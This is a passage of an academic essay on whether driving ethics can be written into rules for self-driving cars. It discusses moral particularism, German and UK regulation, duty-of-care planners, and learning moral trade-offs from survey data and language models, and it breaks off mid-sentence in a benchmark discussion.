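The government published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Its ten principles include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, responding to hazards, behaving predictably, and following instructions from emergency services and other authorised officials. The draft sets the standard of a careful and competent driver, which the department considers higher than that of an average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

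The department asked for views on what "careful and competent" means and received no clear definition. People in its public workshops also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous but could easily describe how such a driver behaves, so the draft lists behaviours. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems, which is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

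Some people wanted a numerical target instead, such as a required percentage reduction in collisions. The department rejected this for now because Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce statistically significant results. Safety also varies between types of road, and collision figures are available only after vehicles are in use.

The draft combines the two designs. Principle 1 requires vehicles to obey traffic law. Under Principle 6, they should minimise risk to their occupants and everyone else, avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group, and minimise potential harm when a risk arises. When crossing a solid line would be safer than staying behind an obstacle, these principles conflict, and the draft gives neither priority.

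As of autumn 2026, the statement was still a draft. In September, ITS UK, which represents the intelligent transport industry, supported it as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

Courts apply the standard to a human driver after an incident, when they know the facts. The government must apply it to a self-driving vehicle before authorising the vehicle, so it has to predict how the vehicle will behave in situations that haven't happened yet. Engineers also can't simply instruct a planner to "be careful". They still have to choose following distances and decide how the car should respond to a raised hand.

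But the standard makes the designers' task easier in one way, because nobody expects a careful driver to have worked out the right response to every combination of features before getting a licence, or to be right every time. If a car has to match that driver, its designers can leave some situations unsettled, provided the car handles them about as well as she would.

### Reversals that follow a rule

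Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept for the sake of argument that a feature can count for an act in one situation and against it in another, but they deny that this makes morality impossible to codify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they argue that the changes may follow a pattern. A short principle can describe such a pattern. Kant, for example, arguably thought that an act's making someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness is compatible with the moral law, and otherwise doesn't count at all.

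The officer in the road fits this reply well. Let *p* be 1 if a person is in the road and 0 otherwise, and let *w* be 1 if that person is an officer waving the car on. A planner could score the case for stopping as:

$$S = 5p - 8pw$$

An ordinary pedestrian gives a score of 5, so the car stops. An officer waving the car on gives 5 − 8 = −3, so the car drives past her. Reversing the feature's effect takes only one extra weight, like the corrections for pairs of features counted in the previous section. Reversals caused by traffic signals are among the easiest to write down, because people have already agreed on what the signals mean.

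The sceptic's argument works only if the reversals follow no finite pattern. McKeever and Ridge argue that this would make moral skill hard to explain, since people with good judgement often handle situations they have never met. They think people can do this only if a limited number of features can be reasons, and a limited number of conditions can switch them on and off in regular ways. Other philosophers reply that moral skill may be more modest, and may fail in entirely new situations.

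If the reply is correct, even very good drivers sometimes have no reliable answer, and a car that lacks one is in the same position. If McKeever and Ridge are correct, there is a complete list, but they don't show that anyone could write it, since a finite list could still contain millions of conditions.

Richard Holton suggests a way to write principles without listing every exception. On his account, "lying is wrong" means that if an act is a lie, and "that's it", then the act is wrong. "That's it" means that no other principle overrides this one in the situation. A car can check only the rules on its own list, so it can't tell whether its designers left out one that applies. Holton thinks that no finite set of principles could explain every moral truth.

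### Guidance from imperfect rules

Rules may guide people better than case-by-case judgement even if every rule has unlisted exceptions, partly because, as Hooker points out, rules let people rely on one another. Dancy replies that people can judge each case separately and still be predictable. His reply is less plausible on the road, where a pedestrian has only a second or two to guess what a car will do.

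Principles also help against special pleading, which means unconsciously interpreting one's duties in one's own favour. Someone who adopts a rule before her own interests are at stake has less room to bend it. Dancy advises looking harder at the case, but defenders of principles consider this unrealistic. A car's designers always decide beforehand, though they may still favour their customers when they choose the rule.

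Research outside ethics offers some evidence that simple rules can beat expert judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a review of studies comparing clinical predictions with mechanical ones, and rules often do better than experts in this literature. But those studies compare predictions with known outcomes, so they don't settle how well rules handle moral exceptions.

A rule's advantage also shrinks as designers add exceptions to it. Pedestrians can easily predict what a car will do if it stops for anyone in the road, but not if the rule has forty exceptions, even though those exceptions may give better results. So designers may sometimes do better to leave out an exception they know about.

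### Computing what nobody can write down

Danaher raises machine learning as an objection to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, because programmers can give a machine a method for learning from cases without stating the moral principles themselves. Face recognition works in a similar way. Most people can recognise a friend's face but couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger pick her out of a crowd. Computers recognise faces well because engineers write a procedure that adjusts the weights in a neural network until it matches photographs to the right people.

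Their argument therefore depends on an ambiguity in "codifiable". If the word means that people can write out the principles, the first premise is doubtful, because a machine may not need them written out. If it covers anything a computer can run, including a network with millions of weights, McDowell and Dancy haven't shown that the second premise is true.

Most philosophers on both sides agree that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. So if every situation has a right answer, some function maps complete non-moral descriptions of situations to right answers. Particularists don't count this function as a moral principle, because it could be an enormous list that explains nothing. But a car's sensors can produce only a finite number of readings in a few seconds, and a computer can in principle follow any finite table from readings to actions. Nobody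 could write or store that table, but it shows that a morality without usable principles may still be computable in principle. The table could still be wrong when two morally different situations produce the same sensor readings.

Dancy's own account makes moral skill sound like something a machine might learn from examples. He compares knowing how cruelty matters with knowing how to use the word "and". Competent speakers understand "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without needing a core meaning that covers both. They have learned a range of uses and can extend it to new sentences.

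The comparison with faces has limits. Engineers can count a system's mistakes with faces because there is a fact about whose face is in a photograph. They can also count its mistakes with an officer's gestures, because she knows what she meant. But whoever labels a photograph of a child crossing on red has no such fact to consult, and has to make a moral judgement about how much her fault should count. Engineers will also find it harder to check a network than a written rule before release. Like the man who wrote 1004, a network can match its designers' answers on every test case and then continue in a way they didn't intend.

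### Whether harm estimates escape the problem

A harm-minimising car seems better able to handle cases where the moral meaning of an action reverses. On a quiet street, it is considerate to stop and wave a waiting pedestrian across. On a road with two lanes in each direction, the same gesture can bring her into the path of a car in the next lane whose driver can't see her. A rule-based car would need an exception for this, but a harm-minimising car could reach the right answer without one if its forecast included the pedestrian stepping out and the other car continuing.

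Whether stopping counts for or against an act depends here on how it affects injuries, while injury itself counts against an act in both cases. This fits a view Dancy attributes to W. D. Ross, that variable reasons can derive from a core of reasons that don't vary. In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002), Garrett Cullity defends weak particularism, the view that some features count for an act in one situation and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Physical injury is a good candidate for a feature that always counts the same way. If so, a harm estimate is based on a more stable feature than a rule about painted lines is.

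A harm-minimising planner still has to interpret the scene. An officer may raise her hand because of a danger the car can't see, so the planner has to estimate how likely a hidden danger is when someone raises a hand. That depends on who the person is, where they are standing and which way they are facing. A rule-based car needs the same details to decide whether to obey.

"Harm" has an open texture, like "vehicle", so designers have to decide whether it covers frightening a cyclist or delaying a passenger on the way to hospital. The weight of a harm can also vary. The Munich planner gives less weight to risks that people bring on themselves by breaking traffic rules. Similarly, a passenger who asks for a faster ride has accepted a risk that a nearby cyclist hasn't.

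Moral features such as fault usually make an injury count for more or less, without turning it into a reason in favour of an act. If a harm-minimising planner gets someone's fault wrong, it will give that person's injury the wrong weight, but this changes its choice only when the options are close. The problem is worse for rules in this respect, because a rule that doesn't account for cases where a feature's effect is reversed can make the car do the opposite of what it should, even in a clear case.

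Some reasons for a car to stop don't depend on harm. If an officer holds back traffic for a funeral procession, a self-driving car might be able to drive through a gap without endangering anyone. A planner that counts only injuries would have no reason to wait, while a simple rule to obey the officer would make the car stop.

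## Leaving morally relevant features out of the decision

Designers who can't write down how every moral feature works could stop the car from using most of them. If the planner can't consider whether someone is a child, nobody has to work out how childhood interacts with fault or consent. In the earlier example of six yes-or-no features and five interchangeable people, each excluded feature greatly reduces the number of cases designers might have to decide.

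| What the car may consider about each person | Descriptions of five people |
|---|---|
| All six features | 10,424,128 |
| Five features, leaving out whether the person is a child | 376,992 |
| Only whether the person caused the danger | 6 |
| None of them | 1 |

With one feature left, designers only have to decide what the car should do if none of the five people caused the danger, if one did, and so on up to all five. A committee that settled one description a minute would finish in six minutes instead of 20 years. But this helps only if the car can ignore the other features without treating people wrongly.

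### Germany's rules for unavoidable accidents

In 2016, Germany's transport minister set up a 14-member commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, and rules 7 to 9 deal with accidents the car can no longer avoid.

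Under rule 7, the car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission knew that this could sometimes go wrong, for example if hitting a road tanker caused an oil spill or other property damage cut off a city's electricity. It accepted that no general rule could cover every situation, but adopted this one because engineers could program it and it would work in most cases.

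Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. The commission held that these choices depend too much on the particular situation for anyone to program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver acts unlawfully by killing one person in an emergency to save several others, but a court may later decide that the driver wasn't culpable. The commission didn't think designers could turn such a judgement, made in hindsight, into instructions written in advance.

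Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

The commission used the example of compulsory vaccination to explain how a car could reduce the number of victims without offsetting them against one another. Vaccination harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and it lowers everyone's risk. Similarly, suppose a car must hit either three people or one. Someone who doesn't know which of the four she will be has a 75% chance of being in the larger group, so she has a good reason to want the car to hit the one person instead. The commission thought such a program could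 be compatible with the German constitution if it reduced the risk to every road user equally.

That condition is hard to meet. Someone who usually cycles alone will nearly always be in the smaller group, while someone who travels by minibus will often be in the larger one. A program that counts people therefore shifts risk from the minibus passenger to the cyclist, even though the program has no information about who either person is.

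The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. When several people are already in immediate danger, choosing the course that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable, but the members couldn't reach a consensus and asked for more research.

### What German law permits

In 2021, Germany put some of these rules into law by adding section 1e to its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). An autonomous vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that, in translation:

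- (a) aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- (b) takes into account the importance of different legal interests if it can't avoid harming one or another of them, with the protection of human life having the highest priority; and
- (c) provides for no further weighting by personal characteristics if it can't avoid endangering one human life or another.

Legal interests are things the law protects, such as life, health and property. The section leaves out the commission's ban on offsetting victims, but it doesn't require a car to save the larger group. A manufacturer could argue that hitting one person instead of three reduces harm, as (a) requires. A critic could reply that the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids that choice.

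In the notes to its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the German government said that regulating individual dilemmas was unworkable because any list of them would have gaps. The sceptic makes a similar argument about combinations, but the government concluded that the law should set general limits rather than keep the cars off the road. The notes give age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics, which leaves it unclear whether the ban also covers choices such as wearing a helmet.

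Most German legal scholars think human dignity rules out sacrificing some people to save others. They rely on a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a law that would have let the military shoot down a hijacked plane. The court held that shooting down the plane would treat the innocent passengers as mere instruments for saving others.

In TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the ethics commission replies that the plane contains real, identifiable people, while a car's programmers don't know who the victims will be. The member also argues that numbers aren't everything, since a car that could merely graze several people shouldn't fatally injure one person instead. The distinction between known and unknown victims is good for judging the decision to install a program. But the program must also be in everyone's interest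 beforehand, and the example of the lone cyclist suggests that it may not be.

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair go further in their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025) and recommend that cars save the larger group. They report that 81.6% of people in one survey preferred to save more lives, even when given the option of treating both groups equally. In a review of the book, Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, points out that they appear to have reversed the survey's figures, which show that 81.6% chose equal treatment and only 17.9% chose to save more lives.

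German law requires a self-driving car to weigh risks, whatever it permits about numbers. The ordinance on approving these vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022, last amended by parliament in May 2026), requires the car to detect people, animals and objects nearby. The car must then weigh the risks to all the legal interests at stake, predict how everyone will move, and brake or swerve accordingly. German law therefore calls for a mostly harm-minimising design that leaves some features out of the decision.

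The ordinance also requires the car to assume that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s², a figure engineers would otherwise have to choose. In the earlier RSS example, using that figure for the front car adds five metres to the safe distance.

### European recommendations

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert group appointed by the European Commission (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) focused more on groups of road users than on individual dilemmas. The experts recommended comparing the harm that self-driving cars do to each group with a benchmark based on conventional driving, and thinking carefully about when a car may break traffic rules. They didn't propose a solution for every dilemma, partly because a car might have difficulty switching from ordinary risk reduction to a special program for dilemmas. They also wanted the public to help find solutions.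 Britain's draft safety principles also protect groups from disproportionate risk.

With this approach, a feature can be left out of the car's decisions but still appear in the statistics. For instance, a planner might ignore whether someone is on a bicycle, while regulators check whether cyclists are suffering more injuries than before.

The European Union's binding 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles contains a ban like the German one on weighting people by personal characteristics. It also forbids prioritising the lives of people inside the car over those of people outside. However, it asks manufacturers to take road users' vulnerability into account. This is easy when comparing a pedestrian with a driver, but harder when a pedestrian is frail, because the extra vulnerability comes from a personal characteristic.

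### Owing care to everyone

D'Amato, Gerdes and colleagues leave much more out of the decision than German law does. They start from the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Under their approach, the car owes this duty to every road user and may not breach it towards one person to resolve a conflict with another.

To turn this into instructions for a planner, they define zones around the car. The duty-of-care envelope is the smallest distance that the car must keep from others, which depends on things like speed, road surface and the type of road user. The much smaller collision envelope is the car's own outline, plus a margin for sensor error. Anyone who enters the duty-of-care envelope, or who the planner predicts will enter it, is an imminent hazard. If the planner also predicts a collision, it works through these options in order:

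1. Avoid the collision, keep everyone outside the duty-of-care envelope and obey traffic law.
2. If that is impossible, allow the imminent hazard inside the envelope, but still avoid the collision and obey the law.
3. If that is impossible, break a traffic rule to avoid the collision, but bring nobody else into the envelope, and end the manoeuvre lawfully or in a safe state.
4. If no trajectory meets these conditions, brake and steer as hard as necessary to lessen the collision, still without bringing in anyone else.

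In a 2023 Stanford HAI interview, *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes applies this approach to an encounter with a cyclist. Suppose a car is travelling at 54 km/h on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and a cyclist cuts across its lane 15 metres ahead. The car takes 0.2 seconds to respond and can brake at 7.5 m/s². It will hit her at about 24 km/h if it brakes and stays in its lane, but will miss her if it swerves over the line.

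If the oncoming lane is empty, the car swerves and then returns to its lane. This breaks a traffic rule, but American law often excuses the violation when it is necessary to prevent a greater harm. D'Amato and colleagues cite a 2016 Texas judgment that a driver may prudently leave the lane to avoid a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

If a car is coming the other way and swerving would bring it inside the duty-of-care envelope, the self-driving car stays in its lane and brakes, even though it will hit the cyclist.

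| Fact about the situation | Effect on the car's choice |
|---|---|
| The cyclist has entered the car's path | Makes her the imminent hazard |
| Swerving would bring someone else into the envelope | Rules out swerving |
| Swerving would break a traffic rule | Rules out swerving only if the car can avoid the collision lawfully |
| The number of people in the oncoming car | None |
| Anyone's age, or whether the cyclist has a helmet | None |
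| How badly each collision would injure people | None |
| Why the cyclist turned | None |

A harm-minimising planner might choose differently. Suppose the car is certain to hit the cyclist if it brakes, with a harm of 0.3 on the earlier scale from 0 to 1. If it swerves, there is a 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 to each of three people, two in the oncoming car and one in the self-driving car. The total risk is 0.3 for braking and 0.15 for swerving, so this planner swerves. The three ranked collision rules that Gerdes and Thornton proposed in 2016 would also favour swerving, because they rank avoiding cyclists above avoiding vehicles.

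Gerdes now argues that people who follow the rules of the road should be able to expect a safe journey, and that a car shouldn't involve them in someone else's conflict. He also thinks the harm calculation is impossible in practice, because nobody can know how other people will react or what an impact will do to them. This objection is strong when the car must compare two similar crashes, but weaker when it must choose between a certain collision and a small chance of one.

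United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets similar limits on swerving. Hölzer reports that swerving must be at least as safe as braking. It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's new path or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than is manageable. Unlike the duty-of-care approach, the regulation requires the car to compare the safety of the two manoeuvres.

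### Ignoring a feature still distributes risk

Krügel and Uhl argue that self-driving cars distribute risk among road users in ordinary traffic, whether or not anyone designs them to. Leaving a feature out of the decision therefore doesn't make the car's behaviour neutral. If a driver and a cyclist each make the same mistake and cut in front of a car that brakes equally hard for both, the driver may end up with a dented door and the cyclist in hospital. In Krügel and Uhl's representative survey in Germany, the manoeuvres people preferred differed significantly from those aimed only at avoiding collisions.

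The size of the envelope also affects who bears the risk. In the cyclist example, suppose swerving would leave 0.8 metres between the two cars. With an envelope of one metre, the self-driving car must brake and hits the cyclist. With an envelope of 0.7 metres, it may swerve and probably hits nobody, but the people in the oncoming car face more risk. D'Amato and colleagues warn that too large an envelope can rule out ways of avoiding a crash. For example, they consider the RSS following distance considerably larger than the legal duty requires. Their planner doesn't calculate how much risk to the oncoming car is acceptable to save the cyclist, but whoever chooses the size of the envelope has partly decided this.

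### Blameless people in danger

Gerdes wants the car to resolve a conflict with the person who created it, but the car has only a fraction of a second to work out who that is. Suppose the cyclist swerved because a parked driver opened a door in front of her. The driver created the danger, but the cyclist is in the self-driving car's path. D'Amato and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an imminent hazard by position instead of fault, so a person can become one even if the self-driving car is at fault for not keeping its distance.

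This makes the rule much easier to compute, but it weakens Gerdes's justification for it, because the cyclist may have done nothing wrong. A better justification is that the people in the oncoming car are outside the conflict, whoever caused it, so the self-driving car can protect them without determining whether the cyclist is at fault. But the rule may allow a near-certain injury to one blameless person to avoid a small risk to another.

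The rule gives less guidance when two blameless people are already in danger. Suppose a falling branch knocks two cyclists into the car's path, one on the left and one on the right, and the car can miss only one. Both are imminent hazards, so the ban on bringing in anyone else doesn't help the planner choose between them. Designers could have the car choose at random, which would give both cyclists an equal chance, or choose the gentler impact, which would require it to estimate harm again. If there were three cyclists on the left and one on the right, designers would also face the question about numbers that the German commission couldn't settle.

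### A car that can't recognise a child

Excluding age can also put children in danger before any dilemma arises. Suppose one in five people waiting at a kerb is a child, and 5% of the children but only 1% of the adults will step into the road. A car that can't tell them apart must use the average of 1.8% for everyone. That is little more than a third of the true figure for a child, so the car may approach too fast.

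The German ban forbids weighting people by age when the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, but a car may still use age to predict what someone will do. German traffic rules also require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, and section 1e requires the car to follow the rules that apply to drivers. Designers can therefore let the planner use age to choose a safe speed, while keeping it out of any decision about whom to hit. They then have fewer moral judgements to make, though the car still has to recognise just as much.

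Recognising children may be difficult. Hölzer points out that smaller people are harder for sensors to detect, and that training data may include too few examples of some groups. To find and reduce differences in detection, engineers have to label people in the data by features such as size and skin tone, then compare error rates. A company that refused to record these features might treat people unequally without noticing.

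### Who should choose the list

A defender of exclusion can argue that the car should ignore some features even if it could detect them perfectly. Examiners often mark papers without seeing the students' names. They could easily find out who wrote each paper, but not knowing helps them treat everyone equally. A ban on weighing lives by age or social status can have the same purpose. In the survey that Paulo and Kirchmair cite, the share of people who preferred to save the person of higher status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% when they could choose equal treatment. When the people at risk differed in age, 61.1% chose to treat everyone equally.

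This reply is a better argument for leaving out status than for leaving out fault. In the same survey, 53.1% still preferred to spare people who were obeying the rules, even when equal treatment was an option. Equality alone also doesn't determine which features to leave out. Ignoring vulnerability treats a driver and a cyclist alike in one sense, but considering it may give them more equal chances of avoiding injury. Choosing between these kinds of equality is a political decision, even when engineers make it.

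The German commission worried about leaving these decisions to programmers. It imagined a car on a hillside road that could either hit several children or drive over a cliff with its passenger. Even if the programmer made the right choice, someone other than the passenger would have decided in advance whether the passenger should die. The commission was also wary of a state that prescribes the correct ethical choice for everyone. It suggested that a public agency collect lessons from accidents. In the TUM interview, the commission member calls for a neutral body because manufacturers might otherwise choose different outcomes for the same scenario.

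Hölzer thinks policymakers should decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable where technical limits make some unavoidable. A legislature can do this well for a feature like age, because voters can understand a ban and object to it. Voters would find it much harder to judge whether an envelope should be 0.7 metres or one metre wide, although in the example the width determines whether the car hits the cyclist.

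German law leaves some choices to a person. If a car can continue its journey only by breaking traffic law, section 1e requires it to stop somewhere safe and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who can approve it. The supervisor can consider things nobody programmed into the car, such as why a truck is blocking the lane and how long it is likely to stay. This works when the car is stopped behind a truck, but a moving car with a cyclist 15 metres ahead has no time to wait for approval.

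## Learning the trade-offs from people instead of writing them down

Legislators and engineers could avoid settling many of these trade-offs by having a program learn them from people's answers. It would train on a limited number of examples and then give an answer in any new situation, so no committee would have to work through ten million descriptions. But designers still have to choose the basis on which the program extends old answers to new cases.

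### Models that vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built an early system of this kind from the answers of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. They argued that a car doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree on ethical principles, because it can use an approximation based on people's opinions. Their method has four steps:

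1. Ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each person's preferences to that person's answers.
3. Combine all the models into one.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the combined model to choose an outcome.

The fourth step applies only when the car has no way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't decide it.

The system describes each outcome *A* with a list of 23 numbers, *x_A*, such as how many girls or male doctors it involves and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter *i* has a list of weights, *β_i*, one for each number. The model multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results to get a score. Because people don't always answer consistently, it treats the difference between two scores as a probability:

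$$P_i(A \succ B) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x_A - x_B)\big)$$

The left side is the chance that voter *i* prefers outcome *A* to outcome *B*. The function *Φ* gives 50% when the scores are equal and 84% when *A*'s score is one point higher.

Suppose a voter's weights are 1 for each adult spared, 1.5 for each child spared, and −0.8 if the group is crossing illegally. Sparing two adults who are crossing illegally scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and sparing one child who is crossing legally scores 1.5. Sparing the child scores 0.3 higher, so the model predicts a 62% chance that this voter would spare the child.

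The model can be applied to dilemmas that nobody has seen because it assumes that each feature changes a group's score by a fixed amount. Crossing illegally, for example, lowers the score by the same amount whether the group is one small child or five adults. The same assumption reduced a billion judgements to six weights. The designers chose this assumption, while the data determine only the weights. Noothigattu and colleagues used this simple form to illustrate their method, which also works with more complex models.

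More complex models need more data. Agrawal and colleagues trained additive models that did well even with small samples. Their neural network did badly with small samples and outperformed the additive models only with much larger ones.

Even the additive model had too little data about each voter. The average voter made about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights, so many different sets of weights would usually fit the same person's answers. In a simulation with ten features, models learned from 30 comparisons per voter led to the same choice as the voters' true preferences 84.3% of the time, rising to 92.4% with 100 comparisons per voter.

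A related project, which allocates food donations in Pittsburgh, got better data by asking fewer people more questions. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of them made up to 100 comparisons, and the models then predicted their choices about 90% of the time. A panel of cyclists, drivers, crash investigators and parents could do something similar for cars, though someone would have to choose its members.

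### From a million models to one

A car can't consult 1.3 million models in a fraction of a second, so Noothigattu and colleagues average everyone's weights in advance. The car then calculates one score for each available outcome and chooses the outcome with the highest score.

This also spares the designers from choosing a voting rule, which can affect what the car does. Suppose half the voters rank five manoeuvres in the order A, B, C, D, E, and the other half rank them D, E, A, B, C. Under a common rule called the Borda count, a manoeuvre gets four points for each first place, three for each second place, and so on. A wins with an average of 3 points, against 2.5 for D. If a parked van then blocks B and C, only A, D and E are left. First place is now worth two points, and D wins with 1.5 points against 1 for A, even though the car wasn't going to choose B or C anyway.

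With averaged weights, a manoeuvre's score doesn't depend on which others are available, so this can't happen. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, in the averaged model, the manoeuvre with the highest score wins or ties for first under most familiar voting rules. The proof covers any rule that treats all voters alike and all manoeuvres alike, and under which a manoeuvre is never worse off for moving up in someone's ranking.

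However, averaging weights isn't quite the same as counting votes, because averaging gives strong preferences more influence. Suppose A scores one point higher than B in two voters' models, and B scores three points higher than A in a third voter's model. On average, B is ahead by a third of a point, so the car chooses B. But the first two voters each have an 84% chance of choosing A, and the third has almost no chance of choosing it, so A would get about 56% of the expected vote.

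Such disagreements were rare in the Moral Machine data. With two options, the averaged model chose the same outcome as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of 3,000 tests, and with ten options it did so in 95.1%. This shows that averaging is a good shortcut, but not that the choices are morally right or even that the voters would agree with them, because the test only compares models with other models.

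With a single average, a minority's preferences can also lose every time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) addresses concerns about fairness by keeping a separate model for each country and applying voting rules to the models' choices over a series of decisions. This could be fairer to voters but treat road users less equally. If 30% of voters would always protect passengers first and the car followed them in 30% of dilemmas, it could spare one pedestrian and hit another in an identical situation because it was following a different group's preference.

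### What the answers can't supply

The Moral Machine asked only about certain deaths, so designers can't use its answers to compare a 1% risk to a cyclist with a 3% risk to a passenger. They also can't simply multiply the learned scores by probabilities. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people prefer to save a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, this doesn't make the young patient nine times as valuable. The 90% could mean that nearly everyone has the same slight preference. To use such scores in a harm-minimising planner, designers would need answers to questions about risks and injuries as well as deaths.

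People's answers may also change when someone asks them again. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people expressed unstable moral preferences, and studies in which models of this kind did poorly on difficult cases, where designers most need help. Designers might save effort with active learning, in which a program chooses the most informative question to ask next. In simulations, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found that this method needs to become more robust to noisy or unstable answers, and to wrong assumptions about the form of people's preferences.

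Researchers sometimes don't follow the recorded answers. In one Moral Machine dilemma, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats instead. More than 99% of the 649 recorded answers let the car kill the people. Agrawal and colleagues' simple model and their neural network both predicted the opposite, and the researchers suspected that the data were wrong. They were probably right, since people strongly preferred to spare humans in similar dilemmas, but the researchers, not the voters, decided which answers to believe.

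Other patterns in the answers are real but objectionable. Goel and colleagues measured how each character's presence changed the chance that their small neural network would spare a group, allowing for the group's size. A pregnant woman raised the chance by 12 percentage points and a baby in a stroller by 11. A criminal lowered it by 10 points, an old woman by 6, a cat by 5 and a homeless person by 4. A car that used this network to choose between lives would break the German ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. Designers could remove age, gender and social status before training, but they would then be choosing the features themselves, as in the previous section.

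### Two raters and 200 collisions

*The Ethical Decision Head* uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that companies also use to train chatbots. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios in which braking couldn't prevent a collision and the car could hold its course or swerve left or right. Two people with no training in Kantian or utilitarian ethics compared pairs of responses and chose the more ethical one. One neural network learned to predict their preferences. A second learned to choose manoeuvres that the first scored highly, and its training also gave some weight to basic safety.

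The researchers then compared the second network's choices with a written utilitarian standard that the car should take the path with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The choices matched in only 42.5% of the 40 test scenarios. Swerving left was the correct answer in half of the full set, so a program that always swerved left would have matched about 50%. When the researchers trained the network on a reward they had written themselves, without the raters, agreement peaked at 90.3% during training.

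The researchers conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the network learned this preference faithfully. Their results don't support this well. The network trained on feedback never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, but raters who admired self-sacrifice would have no obvious reason to reject left turns and accept right ones. The written standard also counts only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passengers to spare pedestrians should have matched it more often. In a caption, they give a more ordinary explanation, that the first network fitted noise in the preference data. They acknowledge that with only two raters, they couldn't separate one person's quirks from a common moral view.

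The 90.3% is also less impressive than it looks, because the network's input included the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions, and a few lines of code could have picked the smallest number. To train the network without raters, the researchers first had to write down the standard that learning was supposed to replace.

Like Pickering and Burnham's "Kantian" car, the paper's own "Kantian" version only had to hold its course in all 200 scenarios, so we can learn little about rules from it. The researchers treat it only as a check that their training software worked. They also define a more plausible rule, a large penalty for swerving into a pedestrian, but leave it switched off by default.

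### Language models on the same dilemmas

Large language models have learned from human writing, so they might have picked up people's moral trade-offs without a special survey. Takemoto gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 versions of these models, using 10,000 for most and 5,000 for those that reason at length before answering. For each version, he calculated the same nine average effects as the original experiment, such as the preference for the young over the old, and measured how far they were from people's.

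Larger models were closer to people, but the distance shrank slowly. It was roughly proportional to *S*^−0.1, where *S* is the model's number of parameters (adjustable values). A model with ten times as many parameters was about 21% closer, so halving the distance would take about a thousand times as many. Models that reasoned at length also did better, especially if they were small. Size explained only about half of the variation between models, and Takemoto relied on published estimates of size for some commercial models.

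A small distance doesn't necessarily make a model suitable for a car. German law requires that age be given no weight in a choice between lives. A model that followed this rule would be at least 0.49 away from people's averages, the size of their preference for the young, even if it matched them on everything else. The measure also compares nine averages, so a model could match all of them and still disagree with most people on particular combinations of features.

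LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using dilemmas as tests of ethics at all. Philosophers use a dilemma to draw out people's intuitions, then change one detail and ask what explains the difference in their reactions. If you think it is permissible to turn the trolley but wrong to push a man in front of it, a certain distinction may explain why. That doesn't show that either judgement is correct, and LaCroix argues that dilemmas have no right answers by design. A program's score on the Moral Machine therefore measures how closely it agrees with the people surveyed. LaCroix worries that a company could use a high score to advertise its car as ethical.

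One reply is that if there are no moral facts, agreement with people is the best available measure. LaCroix accepts this, but says researchers should then call what they are measuring social acceptability. This affects Noothigattu and colleagues less than it might seem, because they say they are aggregating opinions in the absence of agreed principles. It is a stronger objection to treating closeness to the average as a measure of how well a model makes moral judgements.

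LaCroix's claim that dilemmas have no right answers is too strong for some Moral Machine cases. Few people would defend a car that killed four people to save four pets. Engineers could use such cases to detect serious faults, although a car that passed could still have others.

### Traffic rules in combination

Traffic law gives testers firmer answers than trolley problems do. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains about 70,000 multiple-choice questions based on the driving rules of five countries, each with four possible answers, and uses pictures of the scenes made in a driving simulator. Some questions involve a single rule. Others combine fixed rules such as road signs, rules about other road users, or both. The hardest involve rules that conflict, for example when one requires an action that another forbids.

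They tested 14 models that can read both text and images, all from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5 pro got 86.9% of the single-rule questions right and had the best score at almost every level. With more rules, its accuracy fell:

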